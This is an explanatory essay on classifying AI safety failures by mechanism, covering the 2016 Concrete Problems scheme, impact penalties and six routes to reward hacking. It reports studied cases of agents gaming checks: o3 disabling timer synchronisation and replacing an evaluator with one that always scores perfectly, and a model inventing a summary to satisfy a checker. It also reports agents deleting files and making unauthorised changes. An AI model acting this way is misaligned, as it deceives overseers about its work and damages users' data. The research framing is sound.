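# Classifying technical AI safety problems by how systems fail

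## Classifying safety problems by how systems fail

Technical AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems come to cause harm and what engineers can do to prevent it. Its problems range from a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to a coding program that deletes a customer's database, and researchers have been trying to classify them since 2016. Most of their schemes sort problems by mechanism, meaning what goes wrong when a system is built or run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set this pattern with five research problems, grouped by "where in the process things went wrong". Many people instead sort problems by the harm done or by who is to blame.

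### One accident, sorted three ways

The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes an accident on 24 May 2019 involving an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that moves loads around an industrial site. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated a formerly off-limits area as free. A worker was putting labels on pallets beside the vehicle when it put down a pallet of tile in that area and pinned the worker between two pallets. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

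Classifying by harm makes this driverless truck accident a serious injury, like a fall from a ladder. This helps with counting injuries and deciding which to address first, but the two accidents need different fixes. Classifying by responsible party might assign the accident to the person who edited the software, the employer, or the maker of the emergency stop. A court or an insurer needs to know which, but the employer still wouldn't know what to do differently.

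Classifying the accident by mechanism identifies two faults. A software change opened an area to the vehicle while people still worked in it, and the emergency stop failed. The site's engineers could address both by requiring someone to walk the area before anyone marks it as free, fitting the vehicle with a sensor that detects people, and testing the stop button every week.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) applies the same separation to 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Each incident gets one code for the harm and another for how the system failed, so that remedies can target the stage and mechanism that let the harm happen. The study claims only that the two codes occur together, not that one caused the other. This caution seems right, because a short incident report may describe an injury in detail without explaining what caused it.

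### The vocabulary of machine learning

The 2019 vehicle may well have followed only hand-written rules. AI safety deals mostly with systems that learn, so suppose a warehouse company buys a robot that learned its job.

*Machine learning* is a way of building software in which a computer adjusts a program to fit examples or experience, instead of a programmer writing out every rule. The examples are the *training data*. For the robot's camera, they might be a hundred thousand photographs of aisles on which people have outlined the workers, shelves and boxes. An *objective function* is a formula that scores the system's performance as a single number. Training repeatedly adjusts the program to raise this number, or to lower it if it counts errors.

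An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings, registers the result and acts again. Its *policy* is the rule that links each observation to the next action: with this camera image and this battery level, turn left. *Reinforcement learning* produces a policy by trial. The agent acts, a piece of software issues a number called the *reward*, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more frequent. In the simplest case the objective function is the total reward that a policy brings in on average:

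J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over everything random, such as the positions of the boxes. *Deployment* is the move from training to real use, though some systems keep learning afterwards.

Suppose the company gives a reward of 1 for each box delivered and subtracts 0.01 for each second that passes. Taking a shortcut through a busy aisle saves ten seconds, which adds 0.1 to the reward for each trip. Training will favour the shortcut unless collisions waste more time than it saves, because an injury such as a fractured hip lowers the reward only by causing a delay.

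### Failure mode and failure mechanism

Safety engineering already has terms for describing how systems fail. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines a *failure mode* as the manner in which failure occurs. This is what an observer would see, such as a valve not opening, an engine not starting or a software timer running out too early. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015) is the process that leads to the failure, which may be physical, chemical, logical or a combination. The IEC now lists that entry as obsolete, but the distinction between a failure and the process behind it is still useful. Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024) covers the wider circumstances that lead to failure, which can arise as early as specification or design and as late as maintenance.

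In the warehouse, the failure mode is the robot driving into an occupied aisle. The failure mechanism is training on a reward with no term for people. The circumstances might include a rushed week in which nobody reviewed the reward. Reliability engineers call the injury a *failure effect*. They distinguish it from the mode because effects vary so much in severity, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. For example, the robot could drive into the same occupied aisle and injure nobody.

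These words do not have consistent meanings across standards and fields, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out before adopting the definitions of one international standard. That standard's definition of failure also fits learning systems badly. Under it, a system fails when it loses the ability to perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. If the objective function states the requirement, the warehouse robot has arguably not failed, because it delivers boxes quickly, exactly as the objective function specifies. AI researchers therefore tend to measure failure against what the designer intended. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, defines a failure mode as the way a system departs from its intended function.

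AI researchers have also stretched "failure mode" to cover how a failure came about. The failure modes in that same study include misuse and inadequate oversight, neither of which would help anyone recognise a failure on the warehouse floor. Amodei and colleagues likewise call their five problems failure modes, though a problem such as a badly chosen objective function is a mechanism in the engineer's sense.

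The distinction between modes and mechanisms is still worth keeping, because several mechanisms can produce the same mode. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined the mistakes of an AI system for checking patients' medication. It didn't set out to draw this distinction, but it ended up separating failure reasons, which explain why the system went wrong, from failure modes, which describe how the error appeared.

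### Sorting by cause and sorting by remedy

Sorting failures by mechanism requires a rule for deciding when two failures have the same mechanism. A natural rule is to group failures caused by the same flaw in the process that produced the system. Amodei and colleagues sort this way when they ask whether the designer wrote down the wrong objective function, or wrote down the right one but trained the system on poor data. This rule is attractive because fixing a flaw at its source also prevents harms from it that nobody has seen yet.

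Accidents rarely have one cause. *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (Leplat and Rasmussen, 1984) analyses the case of a lorry driver whose usual lorry has broken down. The replacement is unfamiliar and has faulty brakes, and the loaders overload it. Roadworks close the usual route, and the detour has a steep slope. The driver loses control on a curve and hits a wall. Any of these earlier events could be called the cause. Leplat and Rasmussen hold that how far back to trace the causes is a practical judgement that depends on the purpose of the analysis. If a part is easy to replace, investigators usually stop there and call it the cause.

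Leplat and Rasmussen propose looking for a change that would break the sequence of events, whether or not it removes anything that deserves to be called a cause. The analyst draws the accident as a tree of departures from normal work, in which an arrow from X to Y means that Y would not have happened without X. Where several conditions had to meet, as slope, load and brakes did here, removing one of them is enough. They acknowledge that it is very easy to think of many such changes for a single accident, so they suggest laying the diagrams of similar accidents over one another and keeping the changes that would help repeatedly.

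That is close to a second rule, shared remedy, which groups two failures together if the same safeguard would stop both. Safety engineers already tend to work this way. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the standard for listing the ways a product might fail, gives the purpose of the list as choosing treatments and makes the search for causes optional.

Li, Hays and colleagues (November 2026) apply the rule to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their algorithm is meant to tell a developer when to stop testing. It tracks the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, and testing ends when an upper bound on that probability drops below a tolerance the developer has chosen. The bound is meaningful only once someone has decided what counts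 as a new failure, which the mathematics leaves open. One option they give is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have caught it.

For their experiment, they had a language model describe the failures in 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents. The model's instructions state a strict form of the rule, in which two incidents are one failure mode if the same concrete mechanism would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a mechanism. Companion instructions for merging the descriptions into a list add that a shared consequence is never enough to make two incidents the same failure mode. In the main experiment, a program clustered the descriptions by similarity, so the resulting 538 categories only approximate the rule.

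How long testing runs depends heavily on how failures are divided into kinds. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, testing ran for 3,045 sessions on average. A very coarse list of failure modes could have let it stop sooner. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues built an artificial case in which every failure counts as its own kind, so the chance of meeting a new kind stayed at 5 per cent however long the test ran. Two developers with the same agent and the same records could therefore reach different decisions about release because they sort failures differently.

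Sorting by cause and sorting by remedy often give the same groups. Three invented incidents in the warehouse show how they can come apart.

| Incident | Cause | Safeguard that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes a shortcut through a busy aisle and hits a worker | The reward covers only deliveries and time | A laser scanner that cuts the motors when anything comes within a metre |
| The robot hits a kneeling worker after its camera software labels the worker as a box | The training photographs show only people who are standing | The same laser scanner |
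| The robot leaves pallets in front of a fire exit to save time | The reward covers only deliveries and time | A check that rejects any drop-off point near an exit |

Classifying these three failures by cause groups the shortcut with the blocked exit, while classifying them by remedy groups the shortcut with the kneeling worker, since both are collisions.

Even if a better reward would have prevented both the shortcut and the blocked exit, this doesn't show that remedy and cause agree, because "write a better reward" is not specific enough to be a safeguard in the strict sense. In their instructions for merging descriptions, Li and colleagues require that two engineers who read only the description would build equivalent mechanisms. "Subtract 100 for every contact with a person" might meet that requirement, but it would leave the fire exit blocked.

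The better rule depends on the purpose. Someone who designs training methods needs the grouping by cause, because the scanner leaves the faulty reward in place, and that reward may next cause a harm unrelated to collisions. Someone already operating forty robots needs the grouping by remedy. But groups by remedy change whenever a new safeguard becomes available, and a broad enough safeguard puts nearly every problem in one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends taking no consequential action on one unverified input, and applies this control both to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software relied on one sensor, and to an AI agent that acts on a document an attacker has tampered with. The advice is sound for both, but classifying by it would group an aircraft sensor problem with document tampering.

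### Four demands on a classification

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) rejects the idea of a best taxonomy and argues that categories should differ in ways that are useful for a particular purpose, which in technical AI safety is repair. A good scheme should also meet three of the quality criteria in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025): coverage, separation and consistent results from different users.

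A classification scheme should cover the cases. Any scheme can do this with an "other" category, so coverage should be judged by how few cases end up there. The result also depends on which cases one tries. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) objects that categories drawn from threat models and staged tests describe what a system might do, and that only recorded failures show which breakdowns recur in use.

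A classification should give each failure only one place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sorts six well-known disasters into four failure modes, but the 737 MAX appears under two of them, once for depending on a single part and once for using unchecked data from a single source. Both entries describe the same sensor, so the overlap is a defect in the categories. Some incidents do contain several failures, such as the 2019 vehicle case, which involved both a software change and an emergency stop that did not work. The medication study handled such cases by counting failures separately from patients, and found 178 failures in 148 patients.

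Knowing which category a failure belongs to should narrow down what to change to fix it. The categories "human error" and "poor performance" do not meet this standard.

Two engineers who read the same incident report should also classify it the same way. Under either sorting rule they may disagree, because one may trace causes further back than the other, or think of a safeguard the other has never heard of. How often people agree in practice has to be measured.

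These demands conflict. Five broad categories are easier to learn than 538 narrow ones and probably easier to agree on, but narrow categories are much better for locating the part that needs fixing.

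## The 2016 scheme and its ordering rule

Amodei and colleagues limited their 2016 scheme to accidents, so it excludes harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system. They define an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and builds and deploys a system for it that produces harmful and unexpected results.

The word "unexpected" in the definition above excludes a case where the warehouse company foresees that its robot will hit people and deploys it anyway. Another definition in the same paper has no such condition and covers any unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. This second definition suits a classification by mechanism better, because the fault in the reward is the same whether or not anyone foresaw the harm.

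### Three places where things go wrong

The scheme has three branches. In the first, the designer writes down the wrong objective function, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This branch contains side effects and reward hacking. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but can't practically do so often. The system then extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. This branch contains scalable oversight. In the third, the objective is right and the system would behave well if it had perfect beliefs about the world, but its beliefs are imperfect because the training data are too few or badly chosen, or because the model is too simple. This branch contains safe exploration and distributional shift.

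In an interview published by Conn (2016, *Transcript*), Amodei described the third branch more narrowly, as harm done by a system that has not finished learning, like a child who has never touched a stove. That fits safe exploration, but the paper's wording about beliefs also covers distributional shift, which often causes harm after training.

Amodei and colleagues don't give a test for telling the branches apart, but two counterfactual questions supply most of one:

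1. Would the harm persist if the system learned its training objective perfectly, from infinite data? If not, the accident belongs in the third branch. If so, the objective is at fault, and the second question applies.
2. Would the harm vanish if the designer could check the true objective every time? If so, and if the designer had such a check but used it rarely because of its cost, the accident belongs in the second branch. Otherwise it belongs in the first.

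### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose the robot gets reward only for moving a box across the room, and it knocks over a vase on the way. Even a robot that learned perfectly would knock over the vase, because the direct route is faster and the reward has no term for vases. If the designer never thought about vases, this is a side effect. Suppose instead that the robot gets reward for seeing no mess. It may switch off its camera, and a better learner would only find that trick sooner. This is reward hacking, which also comes from a wrong objective.

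In the scalable oversight example, the robot has to throw out rubbish but keep things that belong to someone. Amodei's example in the Conn interview is a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. The robot could ask everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did. So the designer trains it on a few answers, and it throws away tomorrow's ticket, which it would have kept if it could have checked every object without taking up people's time.

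The other two accidents come from ignorance, and a robot with perfect beliefs would avoid both. In the first, the robot pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. In the second, after learning its job on factory floors, it uses the same harsh chemicals in an office and washes somebody's pet with soap because it has never encountered a pet.

The first question works only if the imagined knowledge covers the place where the robot will be used and can be had without running the dangerous trials. Infinite data from the factory would include no office pets, and a robot gathering infinite data by trial would put mops in outlets many times.

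Amodei also mentioned a real case in which Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. Perfect learning would have produced the right labels, so the accident belongs in the third branch, and Amodei traced it partly to the training data. But if the objective only counted correct labels, it penalized this mistake no more than confusing two breeds of dog. The first question still gives a single answer, even though engineers could fix either the training data or the objective.

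### Where the rule gives no clear answer

The second branch is the hardest to keep separate. Suppose the designer replaces a thorough inspection with a quicker proxy, "no visible dirt". A robot that learns this proxy perfectly can still leave dirt under the rug, as in reward hacking. If the designer instead keeps the thorough inspection but applies it to only one cleaning session in ten, more data would fix the problem, as in the third branch. Both cases belong to the second branch because the designer was saving time or money. The same reason could even explain the broken vase, since the robot would not have broken it if it had asked a person before every movement. Two engineers could therefore classify the same accident differently if they disagree about what the designer knew or had the time and money to do.

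The scheme has no branch for some accidents. Amodei and colleagues list "implementation errors" among the causes of accidents in their introduction, but none of the three branches is about them. If a programmer types a minus sign for a plus in the reward code, the result counts as a wrong objective under the first question, although nobody chose that objective. A failed emergency stop, as in the 2019 driverless truck accident, fits no branch. This gap is the first criticism Raji and Dobbe (2024) make in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argue that AI safety research often neglects construction, integration and maintenance, where safety problems are often most pronounced.

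Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, look at the properties of a system near an accident instead of seeking a root cause. They draw on Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways, and that the operators can't understand the interactions that lead to them. For one robot and one vase, the two questions still have answers. For forty robots, a scheduling program and a tired supervisor, probably nobody knows how they would all have behaved under a different reward, which is what answering the questions would require.

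### Do bad objectives have general causes?

Perhaps bad objectives have little in common, and each one just shows that some designer did a poor job. The remedy would then be to choose better next time, and machine learning researchers would have nothing general to study. Amodei and colleagues raise this objection themselves, in their discussion of reward hacking. Their answer comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

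1. Reward hacks turn up in many unrelated fields.
2. They arise from a handful of recurring conditions.
3. Those conditions come with the task, so careful designers face them too.
4. The problem is likely to grow as systems become more complex.
5. Research that weakens these conditions could therefore prevent many bad objectives at once.

The first premise rests on a collection of examples. In one, an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reports the same trouble outside machine learning, where people who verify software commonly find that a correct specification is harder to write than correct code. This evidence shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often designers get their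 objectives right.

For the second premise, Amodei and colleagues list six conditions:

- The agent can confirm its success only through imperfect sensors.
- Complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit.
- A reward for something abstract may depend on a learned model that an agent can fool.
- A measure that normally goes with success stops doing so under heavy optimisation, which economists call Goodhart's law. A robot that earns reward for using bleach may pour it down the drain.
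- A measure can feed on itself, as when a program shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent could tamper with it.

Some of the six items on the list overlap, since Amodei and colleagues call the feedback loop a special case of Goodhart's law. The six also have no common remedy. For example, a cap on the reward rules out some extreme strategies but does not stop a robot from switching off its camera.

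The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which holds for some of the conditions better than others. A colleague reviewing the design would probably have seen the problem with rewarding the robot for using bleach, and Amodei and colleagues concede that very careful engineering might prevent hacks that exploit software bugs. But skill doesn't remove the problem of imperfect sensors. In principle, there is always a reward, defined on what the robot observes and does, that is equivalent to the true objective, but it is often far too complicated to use. Russell and colleagues add that no designer can prove a specification is the right one, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

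The sensor problem seems to persist in systems built since 2016. A contributor to the forum discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that no publicly known way of training language models gives good reason to believe that a model will care about the true state of the world instead of the evidence it receives. The contributor points out that current models tend to seek the appearance of success. This argument is based on experience with the models, not an experiment, but if it is right, even the most competent designer still can't avoid the problem.

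*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) supports the fourth premise with the example of a program rewarded for its score in a video game. As the program gets better at finding unusual strategies, it also gets better at finding glitches that let it raise its score without playing the game properly. In 2016 this was mostly a prediction, and Amodei and colleagues accepted that developers could often correct such faults in simple systems without much harm.

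So the argument holds for sensors and for rewards that an agent can tamper with, but is weaker for the bleach example. That is enough to justify grouping the mistakes in the first branch together. But an engineer would know much better what to change after learning that the robot could fool its camera than after learning only that the objective was wrong.

### Leaving out superintelligence

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI far more capable than people, and much of the public discussion of AI accidents drew on its scenarios. Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion didn't need these scenarios and that they were likely to make it speculative and imprecise. They cited critics including the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who complained in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) that readers took Bostrom's book to be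 about machine learning. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah called the five problems "minor issues today" that would become important in future systems.

In the Conn interview, Amodei called his difference with researchers on long-term risk "tactical". He wanted problems he could test on real systems, revise and test again, and he thought the same problems could lead to Bostrom's scenarios if they occurred in a system more powerful than people.

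Amodei said sceptics responded well to this. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term risk, told a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions. According to Amodei, the doubters had mainly objected to vagueness and could now see how to write a paper on the subject. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned about advanced AI, was also enthusiastic, though four of the authors were technical advisors to his organisation.

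The strongest disagreement from the long-term side is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, summarized in *On AGI Ruin*, that safety strategies for weak systems won't work on powerful ones. The claim isn't aimed at the 2016 paper, but if it is true, researchers may learn little from experiments with cleaning robots about the systems he fears most. It is a weaker objection to the paper's categories, since a superintelligent system can still have the wrong objective.

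Raji and Dobbe make the opposite objection, that the scheme is still too theoretical and researchers should derive safety problems from real deployments. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) offers some support for keeping to ordinary systems. It reviews mainly peer-reviewed research, finds work on a wide range of risks, and proposes treating AI safety as part of general technological safety.

### Two contemporary schemes

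Russell and colleagues, who first published their priorities in 2015, divide research on robust AI into four areas. Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether it was the right system to build. Security concerns manipulation by unauthorised people, and control concerns whether anyone can correct a faulty system once it is running. They cover these areas for both the short term and the long term, and add economics, law and ethics.

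Their account of validity starts from the form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was a bad requirement. For example, if ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, the robot can dump its dirt and collect it again forever. Amodei and colleagues would call that reward hacking and put it in the first branch, whereas a false φ resembles distributional shift, which is in the third. Validity includes both. Verification covers the implementation errors that the 2016 scheme has no category for, and control can include the failed emergency stop.

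Taylor and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from very advanced AI. Their eight topics serve two aims: value specification, which means getting the objective right, and error tolerance, which means keeping the system safe when the objective is wrong. They admit that the distinction is blurry. Their scheme is closer to sorting by remedy than by cause. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. This one accident falls under two topics because it has two safeguards. Under "inductive ambiguity identification", researchers would train the robot to notice that the question is unclear and ask a person. Under "conservative concepts", they would train it to assume that doubtful things aren't food.

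The table shows roughly where the five problems from 2016 fall in these schemes. The middle column applies Russell and colleagues' definitions, and the last column follows MIRI's own chart.

| Problem in the 2016 scheme | Russell and colleagues | MIRI's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Validity (bad requirement) | Error tolerance |
| Reward hacking | Validity (bad requirement) | High reliability |
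| Scalable oversight | Control, in part | Error tolerance |
| Safe exploration | No clear place | Error tolerance |
| Distributional shift | Validity (false assumption) | Error tolerance |

Taylor and colleagues also draw some boundaries differently within these groups. They treat detecting cases where the training data don't settle the right reward as part of ambiguity identification, while Amodei and colleagues treat scalable oversight as a separate problem. The oversight topic in Taylor and colleagues' scheme is about systems that may deceive the overseer even when feedback is easy to get. For example, a program that writes novels could plagiarise one in a way that a human reader would miss, even if the reader were cleverer than the program. Another of their topics, preventing incentives to manipulate operators or compete for resources, has no counterpart among the five problems.

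Side effects and reward hacking share a branch in the 2016 scheme but are in different groups on MIRI's chart. A limit on how much the robot may disturb its surroundings could protect the vase even under a bad objective, whereas the robot that switches off its camera needs a goal defined by the state of the room instead of the camera image. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which compares these and other agendas, puts both problems under value specification and puts safe exploration and distributional shift under safe learning, in agreement with the first and third branches of the 2016 scheme.

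## Side effects and reward hacking

The first branch of the 2016 scheme covers two ways an objective can be wrong. A *side effect* is harm to something the objective leaves out, such as the vase in the office robot's path. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as the robot does when it switches off its camera.

The simplest way to tell side effects from reward hacking is to ask whether the designer got the result that the objective was supposed to represent. The vase example is a side effect because the box arrived, but moving it caused too much damage. The camera example is reward hacking because the office stayed dirty.

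Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, to make a set of failing tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. This looks like reward hacking, because no test fails any more but the software is as broken as before. It also looks like a side effect, because the agent has destroyed files that nobody asked it to touch. Judged by the result, it is reward hacking, since the company still has no working software. If the tests were also the only record of how the software should behave, losing them is a second failure, a side effect. The distinction matters for the repair, because making the test files read-only would save them but would not stop the agent from writing software that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

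### Penalties for side effects

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. The robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such case. They suggested penalising change in general. In its basic form, an *impact penalty* turns the reward into

R_total = R_task − β · d(s, b)

where s is the state of the world after the robot has acted, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d is a measure of the distance between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is too small, the robot breaks the vase anyway. If β is too large, it never moves the box, because moving a box is also a change. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing b.

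If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, which is the obvious choice, the robot loses reward for every change, whoever makes it, and so has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call this interference and give the example of an agent that takes food away from a person eating it.

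Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The person finishes lunch in both versions, so the robot is not penalized for allowing it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. If it means stopping its motors, a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it.

The designer also has to decide when the imagined inaction begins. If it begins at the start of the job, the robot may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose the robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after earning the reward, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

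If the comparison with doing nothing restarts at every step, the penalty can fail to deter delayed damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door. A penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase when the door opens, whether or not the robot shuts it later. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing would let the vase break, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. For this reason, they recommend comparing the robot's actions with doing nothing from the beginning of the job.

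Amodei and colleagues also suggested using a policy already known to be safe, if slow, as the baseline and having the agent improve on it. This requires such a policy for that particular office, and the agent isn't penalized for any harm the policy itself does. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to be whatever happens by default, so that the penalty leaves out harm the agent did not cause. A safe-policy baseline can penalize the agent for such harm. If the policy includes closing the windows when it rains, a robot that leaves an open window as it found it is penalized for the wet carpet.

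The distance d is also hard to define. A spinning fan counts as either unchanging or constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the room. One early measure was whether the agent could still return to the starting state. It penalizes breaking an egg to make an omelette as much as setting the kitchen on fire, since neither is reversible.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2019, looks at all the states the agent could still bring about. For each possible state, let n′ be the number of steps needed to reach it from the baseline, and n the number needed from where the agent has actually ended up. In a world without chance, the loss for that state is

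max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

where γ is a number slightly below 1, and the penalty is the average loss over all states. Take γ = 0.9, inaction as the baseline, and a room containing only a box and a vase. Carrying the box around the vase takes two steps. Carrying it straight across takes one and breaks the vase. The table gives γ to the power of the distance, with 0 for a state that the robot can never reach again.

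| State to be reached | After doing nothing | After the long route | After the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the left, vase whole | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Box on the right, vase whole | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Box on the left, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Box on the right, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

If the extra step reduces the robot's task reward by 0.01, any β above about 0.026 makes the long route the better choice, even though the designer never included a term for the vase in the reward.

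*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020), is a similar method that measures how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn on a set of other tasks. Both methods worked well in small grid worlds. But a real office has vastly more than four states, and an average over all of them gives a vase no more weight than a paper clip.

### Damage by software agents

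Many of today's agents are language models with access to a computer. They usually work from a user's instruction instead of a reward function, and a side effect is the damage they do while carrying out that instruction. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success". It is a practical danger because a user who sees the task finished has little reason to look for damage.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Overwriting accounts for 44 per cent and deletion for 39 per cent, including cases where agents wiped entire drives. In 42 per cent, the harm extended beyond the agent's project, for example to system files or passwords. In 29 per cent, users needed substantial effort to recover, such as restoring backups, and a leaked password cannot be made secret again. The cases were all reported ones, and some are exploits,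 so the percentages describe the kinds of damage agents do but not how often it happens.

Agents can do damage even when a request is worded harmlessly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) varied ordinary requests to find versions that had this effect, then grouped 437 successful variations against Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Agents cleared whole areas of the disk to guarantee a "clean" start, deleted items that were missing from the other side when synchronising folders, and irreversibly altered the original data when tidying spreadsheets. These cases resemble the vase example, since the users presumably wanted their data kept and didn't think to ask.

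The best source on how often agents cause side effects is *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program replays the agent's changes and flags any that are not on the list. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Task success was a poor predictor of unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

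The headline figure of 12.8 per cent is the share of successful runs that included an unauthorised change. It includes runs from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one, and the check for success doesn't really apply to these tasks. Without them, the figure drops to 4.1 per cent. That is probably closer to the rate of side effects in the 2016 sense, because guessing between two emails is a different mistake from damaging something the user forgot to mention. Both figures count unauthorised changes regardless of harm, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. Even so, 4.1 per cent is a high rate for an assistant with access to a company's email.

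The 2016 account doesn't explain why some of these agents went wrong. The robot broke the vase to save time, whereas the office agents often did extra work. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Agents overreached like this in 11 per cent of the runs designed to tempt them to do so, a higher rate than for the other unambiguous traps. Agents that learned to look helpful might well behave this way, but the benchmark doesn't test what causes the behaviour.

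A policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Designers of impact penalties face much the same trade-off when they choose β.

### Six routes to a false score

An impact penalty does little to stop a robot from switching off its own camera, because doing so barely disturbs the office. Amodei and colleagues listed six conditions that can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the job. Examples from real systems now exist for most of the six.

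With *partial observation*, the score depends on what a sensor or checker can detect. The cleaning robot could cover a mess with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out a new one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a similar problem in an office setting. A model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the checking script tested only the number and format of the answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

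*Complicated systems* have more bugs. The 2016 example was that a player can run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a newer one. METR, which tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

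*Abstract rewards* are a problem because nobody can write a formula for something like "a good grasp", so designers train a second model to score it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a robot that fooled such a model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to pick up.

For *Goodhart's law*, Skalse and colleagues give the human example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants in order to appear more selective.

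*Feedback loops* are the worst fit for the name "hacking". The program that shows popular advertisements in larger type counts clicks correctly and tricks nobody, but the clicks no longer show which advertisement is useful.

The last route is to tamper with the device that computes the reward, which is part of the agent's environment. If a person helps compute the reward, the agent could have a reason to coerce them. METR saw this kind of tampering in software when it gave o3 a programming-contest problem. The model replaced the evaluation program with one that always returned a perfect score.

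### Goodhart's law in four versions

Goodhart's law is one of the six routes, but it could easily be the name for most of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four ways for this to happen:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
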